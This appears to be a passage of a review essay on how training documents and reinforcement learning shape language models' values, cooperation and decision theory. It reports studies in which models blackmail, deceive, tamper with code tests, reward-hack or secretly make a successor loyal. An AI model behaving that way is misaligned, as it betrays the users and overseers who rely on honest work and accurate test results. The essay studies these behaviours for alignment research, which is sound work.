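The AI behaved well in all the examples of resisting temptation, but training worked much better on examples in which the AI also discussed its values. Training on examples of the AI advising a user achieved the same result as the best set of temptation examples with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user, not the AI, faced the temptation.

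This is good evidence that explanations add something to demonstrations, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. To get responses with more reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be honest and to leave important decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, but the instructions may have improved the responses in other ways. The plainer responses also included some reasons. In one that Kutasov and colleagues reprint, the AI refuses to sabotage a competitor because that would compromise its integrity. A better test would train one copy of a model on the full responses and another on the same responses with the reasons cut out.

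These examples were all conversations, but Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long description of how Claude should think and behave, and on stories about AI characters who live up to it. Anthropic explains its reasons throughout the constitution because it thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but training on the documents and stories together reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

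Models whose answers to open-ended questions fitted the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so their stated views partly predicted their behaviour. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, much as a student can know a theory without endorsing it.

### Effects after more training

Developers normally train a model further before they release it, so the effects of documents matter in practice only if they survive that training. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, training like that used for real products removed nearly all the extra deception and all the extra tampering with code tests, which were the worst effects. Some smaller increases in cheating remained, though a few of these could have been due to chance.

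In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found a more lasting effect. They trained fairly small models from scratch and varied what the models read about AI. The models then answered thousands of questions in which an AI system could take a good action or a tempting bad one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to it. The table shows the percentage of questions on which they chose the bad action.

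| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 |
| Web text plus documents about AI behaving well | 9 | 6 |

The benefit of training on texts about well-behaved AI remained after the models were given identical training on conversations. With a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on those texts chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The harm from texts about badly behaved AI didn't last. After the same conversation training, the model trained on them chose the bad action less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

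These documents were more like case studies than lectures, because they described AI systems choosing in situations like those in the test and explained why the systems rejected the other option. Each matching question had about 2,800 such documents. The models only picked between two written answers, so the test measured stated choices.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a sharp difference between what a model endorsed and how later training changed it. Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, perhaps because they associate cheating with being bad. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, using a prompt during the coding training that described cheating as acceptable prevented this. To test whether training on documents beforehand could do the same, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented this kind of cheating,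 known as reward hacking, as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests.

The documents seemed to work, in that the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking when asked directly, defended it in debates and approved more of its own cheating. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat on coding problems, it misbehaved more widely than models not trained on the documents. Its overall misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

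Jose and Stastny could control the effects of later training when the documents taught a new association. Models trained on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views adopted those views when they later learned to cheat. The researchers suggest that documents are better at creating associations than at overriding old ones. In both experiments the model appeared to have accepted the lesson, so its answers did not help predict which result would follow. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents encouraged.

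Training on documents can also have effects that appear only after further training. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained two models on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated traits, such as loving owls and loving acacia trees. This hardly changed the models' behaviour. But after further training on questions and answers that showed only one trait, they displayed the other in 23 to 93 percent of responses. Models that hadn't been trained on the documents never did.

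### Describing and recommending

Training a language model on descriptions such as "people often defect" can change its behaviour, even without recommendations such as "you should defect". Kumar and colleagues' documents contained no instructions to overfish, and Hu and colleagues' documents about a cheating Claude contained no encouragement to cheat.

Less evidence exists on whether recommending a behaviour has a larger effect. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents about what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, what Claude tends to be like and what Claude prefers. They had most success with documents that imitated ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely. They suspect that open discussion lets a model explore the ideas instead of treating the constitution as a set of orders. But the web-style documents also came in more varied formats, which may have helped.

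A model may absorb an idea even from a text that criticises it. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mayne and others in which models adopted claims that the training documents had marked as false. Training a model on a chapter that explains causal decision theory to reject it could therefore make the model more likely to use the theory, although models may not learn a decision rule in the same way as a factual claim.

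### Documents about decision theory

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which the documents taught CDT, EDT or expected utility theory.

The existing experiments suggest that training a model on many documents defending CDT would probably make it more likely to say that CDT is correct, but it is much less clear that the model would start taking both boxes or defecting against copies of itself. Teaching CDT to a model that already favours one box means overriding an existing association, which Jose and Stastny's documents failed to do. Teaching EDT to such a model would be easier, but the effect would be harder to detect because the model already favours the choice EDT recommends.

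Decision theories also differ from most of the lessons in these experiments. A model can easily recognise blackmail, but a model that accepts EDT must first notice that its choice is evidence about someone else's. An agent negotiating prices by email might never consider that the other company uses the same model. Many of the documents in the experiments described how Claude or other AI systems behave, whereas a textbook explains what CDT recommends, and perhaps argues that it is right, without claiming that the reader already follows it.

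Researchers could adapt Kumar and colleagues' design by writing matched sets of articles that differ only in whether they defend CDT or EDT. They could train copies of one model on each set, ask the resulting models which theory is correct, and then have them run simulated companies in which they sometimes deal with copies of themselves. Hahm and colleagues' results suggest also training the models to take one box in Newcomb's problem, to see whether those trained on the EDT articles also begin to cooperate with their copies.

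## Training language models on problems, choices and rewards

Economics students read textbooks and also do problem sets. Developers can train a model in a similar way, by giving it questions with correct answers, showing it calculated choices to copy, or rewarding it based on how its own choices turn out.

### Practising economics questions

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 1,800 questions, mostly about economics and game theory, and then had it play games it had not practised. They built the model, Recon, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has about 7 billion weights and already wrote out its reasoning before answering.

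A larger model first attempted all the questions, and Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Recon on the 868 solutions that reached the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning, in which Recon gained 5 points for an exactly correct answer, lost 3 for a wrong one, and lost 4 or 5 for ignoring the required format. None of the points depended on playing against an opponent. On 300 new questions of the same kinds, the number of correct answers rose from 145 to 179 after fine-tuning, and to 186 after reinforcement learning.

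Two copies of the model played each of ten games against each other 20 times. Zhou and colleagues counted how often the copies reached an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing only its own choice. The table shows the results for four of the games and the total.

| | Equilibria before training | Equilibria after training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (20 plays) | 19 | 20 |
| Wait-Go (20 plays) | 5 | 13 |
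| Hot-Cold (20 plays) | 13 | 19 |
| Trigame (20 plays) | 13 | 10 |
| All ten games (200 plays) | 118 | 137 |

The overall rate rose from 0.59 to 0.69. With so few plays, the true rise for these ten games could be anything from about 2 to 17 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from two games, Wait-Go and Hot-Cold, which account for 14 of the 19 extra equilibria.

The prisoner's dilemma matters most for the dispute about economics students, but the experiment could hardly have detected a rise in defection in this game. Both copies already defected in 19 of 20 plays, so the rate could rise only from 0.95 to 1.00, and a single play accounted for that rise. Even 20 defections in 20 plays are compatible with a true rate of about 86 percent. To test whether economics questions make models less cooperative, researchers would need to start with a model that sometimes cooperates. Bauman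 made the same point about economics majors when he suggested that some were "born guilty".

Counting equilibria as successes also favors one side in the dispute over decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect. Two evidential decision theorists who knew they were copies of each other would both cooperate and earn more than if both defected, but would score zero on this measure.

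Zhou and colleagues also had the model play ten other games against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, ten times each. Its wins rose from 49 out of 100 before training to 56 afterwards, which could easily be chance. It won all ten prisoner's dilemmas both times.

It is also hard to tell whether economics caused the improvement in self-play. Recon's training included step-by-step reasoning, solutions by a stronger model and practice in giving answers in the right format, any of which could have helped. A fairer test would be to train another copy of the original model on the same number of questions about another subject, such as chemistry, and compare the two, much as Girardi and colleagues compared economics students with a nutrition class.

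More than a third of the questions were about repeated games, in which self-interested players can keep each other cooperating by threatening to punish anyone who stops, so the questions did not simply teach that rational players defect. Another 75 covered the certainty effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes that helps explain why people choose Gamble 1 in Allais's first pair. But Zhou and colleagues did not report whether these questions changed Recon's choices between gambles.

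### Copying calculated choices

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, leaves much more room for change because it cooperates nearly all the time. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of it to be self-interested and another to be moral. They had first described these two characters in the prompt, but GPT-4o still cooperated at a high rate in both roles.

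The training used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing. Lu and colleagues assumed that 33 percent of people cooperate when they move first. When they move second, 28 percent were assumed to cooperate if the first player cooperated, and 11 percent if the first player defected. Lu and colleagues took these figures from an earlier experiment with people, then calculated the best strategy for each character.

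In one of their examples, two cooperators get 81 points each and two defectors get 38 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. A self-interested player who moves second should always defect, because 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. If she moves first, her expected payoffs are

$$\text{cooperate: } 0.28 \times 81 + 0.72 \times 34 \approx 47.2$$

$$\text{defect: } 0.11 \times 90 + 0.89 \times 38 \approx 43.7$$

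so she should cooperate and hope that the other player returns the favour. Her best strategy is to cooperate first but never return cooperation.

The moral character follows an idea that economists took from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act on rules they could want everybody to follow. The character gives half the weight to its own expected payoff and half to what it would get if the other player used the same strategy. With these payoffs, returning cooperation instead of exploiting it lowers the character's expected payoff from about 51.2 to 49.7, averaged over moving first and second. But two players who both return cooperation get 81 each, while two who both exploit it average 62. Returning cooperation therefore scores (49.7 + 81)/2, or about 65, and exploiting it scores (51.2 + 62)/2, or about 57.

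Each copy of GPT-4o trained on 400 examples like this, with different payoffs and the calculations written out. Lu and colleagues then tested both copies on the same game and on simple trust and ultimatum games, which the training did not include. The percentages in the table are averages over six sets of payoffs for each game.

| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested copy | Moral copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
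| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: returns cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Trust game: sends money | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Trust game: returns money | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum game: offers half | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal offer | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

The two copies clearly behaved differently when they moved second in the game they had practised. But the self-interested copy cooperated every time it moved first, even though it would have earned more by defecting if its own stated guesses about the other player were right. Lu and colleagues suggest that this came from the choice of training examples, many of which had payoffs that made cooperating the best first move. The copy seems to have learned that common answer better than it learned to calculate the best move.

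The training partly carried over to the trust game. A self-interested player who receives money should never return any, but the self-interested copy returned money 55 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for GPT-4o and 33 percent for people.

In the ultimatum game, training made the self-interested copy less likely to act in its own interest. Even the most lopsided offer gave the receiver 15 points, compared with 10 for refusing, so accepting always earned more points. GPT-4o accepted 92 percent of unequal offers, while the self-interested copy accepted only 56 percent and never accepted the most lopsided one. The moral copy nearly always refused that offer too, although accepting also scores higher under its formula. Testing the copies only in the prisoner's dilemma would have made the training look much more successful than it was.

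Lu and colleagues also tested the copies on tasks very different from the training. In one, they set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged competition, the self-interested copy charged the equilibrium price. The moral copy charged well below that, and the original GPT-4o charged slightly above it.

The self-interested copy's price is what the theory predicts, but the moral copy's is odd. The moral copy's formula gives half the weight to what a firm would earn if its rival did the same thing. Two similar firms that always charge the same price earn most at the monopoly price, so the formula favours prices above the equilibrium. The moral copy may have learned a general idea of being good, including being fair to customers, instead of the rule that generated its training examples. If so, the training did carry over to a very different task, but the copy had not learned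 quite what the researchers meant to teach.

### Choosing an attitude to risk

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tried to install a more precise preference. They gave models a choice between two investments, described by their expected return and standard deviation, and required a one-letter answer. They assumed that a model values an investment at

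$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\beta$ measures how much the model dislikes risk. How strongly it favours investment B over A then depends on the difference in value:

$$\log\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \kappa\,(V_B - V_A)$$

When $\kappa$ is close to zero, the model chooses almost at random, and when $\kappa$ is large, even small differences in value make its choice nearly certain.

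Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to match the odds this formula gives for a chosen $\beta$. One copy's target was 0.0001, which represents near indifference to risk, and the other's was 0.0045. They then estimated $\beta$ from each copy's choices between pairs of investments it had not seen in training.

Suppose investment A returns 6 percent on average with a standard deviation of 10, and investment B returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30. The last column shows the formula's results using the published estimates, leaving out any tendency to favour an option because of its position.

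| | Estimated $\beta$ | Estimated $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.009 | 0.039 | 48% |
| Target of 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 0.719 | 79% |
| Target of 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.001 | More than 99% |

Both copies missed their targets by too little to matter in practice. Buchanan and Foster write that the targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors, both targets lie just outside those intervals.

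Before training, Llama had the strongest estimated risk aversion of the three, but it chose between these investments almost at random. Training made its choices much more consistent as well as less cautious. An investor who wanted the same answer each time might value the consistency more.

Training did not improve every kind of consistency. Llama's transitivity score fell from 0.994 before training to 0.958 in the copy with a target of 0.0045, even though the target formula always satisfies transitivity. Adding a third investment that is clearly worse than another option should also leave the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other unchanged. Consistency on this measure rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for the nearly indifferent copy but fell to 0.80 for the other.

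Buchanan and Foster tested transfer only to new numbers in the same kind of question. They did not test whether the less risk-averse copy would also recommend a bolder career move or write bolder investment advice. Their main test also did not let the models reason before answering, and a model that reasons at length might override a preference it learned when trained to give one-letter replies. Lu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that a preference this precise would carry over to a different task.

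### Reasoning models and the common pot

Developers now train many models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, largely by rewarding correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. These *reasoning models* have had a lot of practice at finding the best answer to a problem. If they treat a public goods game as another problem with a correct answer, they should contribute less than other models.

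In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado reported that GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time in a public goods game, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed only 20 percent of the time. Each player had to either keep 100 points or contribute them all. In the same year, Piedrahita and others studied public goods games in which players could join an institution that punished free riders, and found that reasoning models such as o1 again often failed to cooperate. When Lu and colleagues gave two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, the same games they gave GPT-4o, the small models hardly ever cooperated, except that they accepted offers in the ultimatum game.

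Comparing o1 with GPT-4o does not show that training on reasoning makes models selfish, because the models may also differ in the text they were trained on, in how OpenAI trained them to behave towards users, and in much else that the company has not published. Comparing economics majors with everyone else has the same problem. Models can differ substantially even when nobody has set out to teach them economics. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, estimated risk aversion varied by a factor of nearly four across twelve models.

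Li and Shirado also ran a better-controlled test, in which they prompted GPT-4o to reason in several steps before choosing. Its contributions fell by about half. Differences in training cannot explain the fall, because the model was the same. But the test measures the effect of reasoning just before a choice, not of months of training on reasoning problems. The wording of the prompt could also explain part of the fall, since asking a model to think step by step may suggest that the game is a puzzle with a right answer.

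Researchers could isolate the effect of mathematics training by saving copies of one model before and after it and having both play the same games. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison with economics questions instead of mathematics, but their model defected almost every time even before training.

### From practice to theory

The experiments above taught models how to reason or choose and then looked at their choices. In August 2026, researchers tested the reverse by rewarding Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for its choices in twin prisoner's dilemmas and then asking it which decision theory was correct.

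They wrote 32 versions of the game. In one, two stallholders at a fair each choose whether to hold their price or slash it, and the other stallholder is the same model reading the same instructions. In the basic version, two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. The prompts avoided words such as "cooperate" and "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game.

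At each step of training, Kimi wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers scored each response by the average number of points its choice would earn against the choices in the other 15. Training then made responses that scored above the average for that prompt more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

This method favours defection however many of the responses cooperate. Suppose a share $c$ of a large group cooperates. A cooperating response meets another cooperator with probability $c$ and a defector otherwise, so it scores

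$$c \times 1 + (1-c) \times (-1) = 2c - 1$$

and a defecting response scores

$$c \times 2 + (1-c) \times 0 = 2c$$

The average for the whole group is

$$c(2c-1) + (1-c)(2c) = c$$

Cooperating responses are therefore $1-c$ below the average, and defecting responses are $c$ above it. If 90 percent of the group cooperates, cooperators score 0.8, defectors score 1.8 and the average is 0.9. Training makes defection more likely, $c$ falls, and the same thing happens at the next step. (In a group of 16, defectors lead by 17/15 of a point instead of exactly 1, because no response plays against itself.)

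The average score is $c$, so it falls too. The training always favours the highest-scoring responses, which moves Kimi towards a result where every copy scores 0, although each could have scored 1. The only exception is a group in which every response cooperates, because the scores are then equal and there is nothing to reinforce.

The scoring compares acts the way CDT does. It measures how much better one response would do by defecting while all the others stay the same. If the researchers had instead scored each response against an exact copy of itself, cooperating would have earned 1 and defecting 0, and the same kind of training would have favoured cooperation. In a related result, Bell and others proved in 2021 that when rewards depend on an agent's general way of choosing as well as on the act itself, certain common kinds of reinforcement learning can settle only on behaviour that fits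 CDT.

Kimi's opinions also changed, which was much less predictable. The researchers asked it 1,000 times to name the correct decision theory, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. On 24 of the 130 questions about attitudes in DTBench, Kimi moved from an answer that fitted only EDT to one that fitted only CDT, and on 2 it moved the other way.

Only 3 of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, and 3 were abstract questions about the theories. So the change went well beyond the game Kimi was trained on.

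Kimi's opinion had changed more on some questions than on others. LessWrong, mentioned in the table, is an online forum where many users favour one-boxing and cooperating with copies.

| Kimi's answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in a twin prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
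| Prefers CDT to EDT, after reading that LessWrong users favour one-boxing | 12% | 25% |

The first two answers after training are hard to reconcile. When the question mentioned LessWrong, Kimi tended to reason its way to agreeing with most of the forum's users that cooperating is rational. A model that had firmly accepted CDT should have called the advice to cooperate irrational.

Schwitzgebel and Rust similarly suspected that ethicists' voting habits might shape their principles, rather than the reverse. But Kimi practised arguing for defection as well as defecting, because reinforcement learning also makes the reasoning in a successful response more likely. It wrote nearly 36,000 responses during training. In a sample from the start, it decided to hold its price because its copy would reach the same conclusion. In a sample from the end, it argued that slashing the price paid more whatever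 the other stallholder did, and that its choice could not influence a simultaneous one. The training had in effect made Kimi rehearse the case for CDT thousands of times, so this is not a pure test of whether habits change opinions.

Kimi may also have learned a looser association between defection and CDT, because texts about the prisoner's dilemma often link the two. A model used to defecting may then name CDT as well. To test this, researchers could train one copy to defect without writing any reasoning, and another to cooperate, and compare their opinions. The researchers did not report training either copy. They trained one final model, after a trial run with broadly similar results, so the 1,000 answers measure that model's opinions precisely but show little about how much the effect would vary if they repeated the training.

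Nor does EDT always recommend cooperating with a copy. Two copies of a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the model picks its words partly at random. What matters is how much Kimi's choice reveals about its own tendency to cooperate. Suppose it has no idea what that tendency is, and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it cooperates, the chance that its copy does too is two-thirds, and if it defects, the chance is one-third. Its expected scores are then

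$$\text{cooperate: } \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-1) = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

$$\text{defect: } \tfrac{1}{3} \times 2 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

and EDT recommends defecting. It recommends cooperating only if Kimi thinks its copy is more likely than this to do the same as it does. A model could learn to defect in these games without giving up EDT, which makes it more striking that Kimi moved towards CDT.

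Half of the 32 prompts gave a lone defector 10 points instead of 2. If a fraction $c$ of the responses to these prompts cooperate, the group's average score is $9c - 8c^2$, which is highest when $c$ is about 56 percent. Even someone choosing on behalf of all the copies would therefore want about 44 percent of them to defect.

The researchers emphasise that they showed only that the effect is possible. They designed the games to produce it with as few resources as possible, and they think developers are very unlikely to train their products on anything so close to a twin prisoner's dilemma. More ordinary training with several agents may push models towards CDT much less strongly, but there could be far more of it. They have no good estimate of how large the effect would be, and they think further training might easily reverse it.

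They also suggest untested ways to prevent it. A developer could tell the model to work out which strategy it would want all its copies to follow, and then follow it. With the basic payoffs, the model would always cooperate, so there would be no defections for the training to reinforce. With the larger prize for defecting, it would have to cooperate about 56 percent of the time. A model may not be able to randomise that reliably by itself, so the researchers propose giving it a random number generator.
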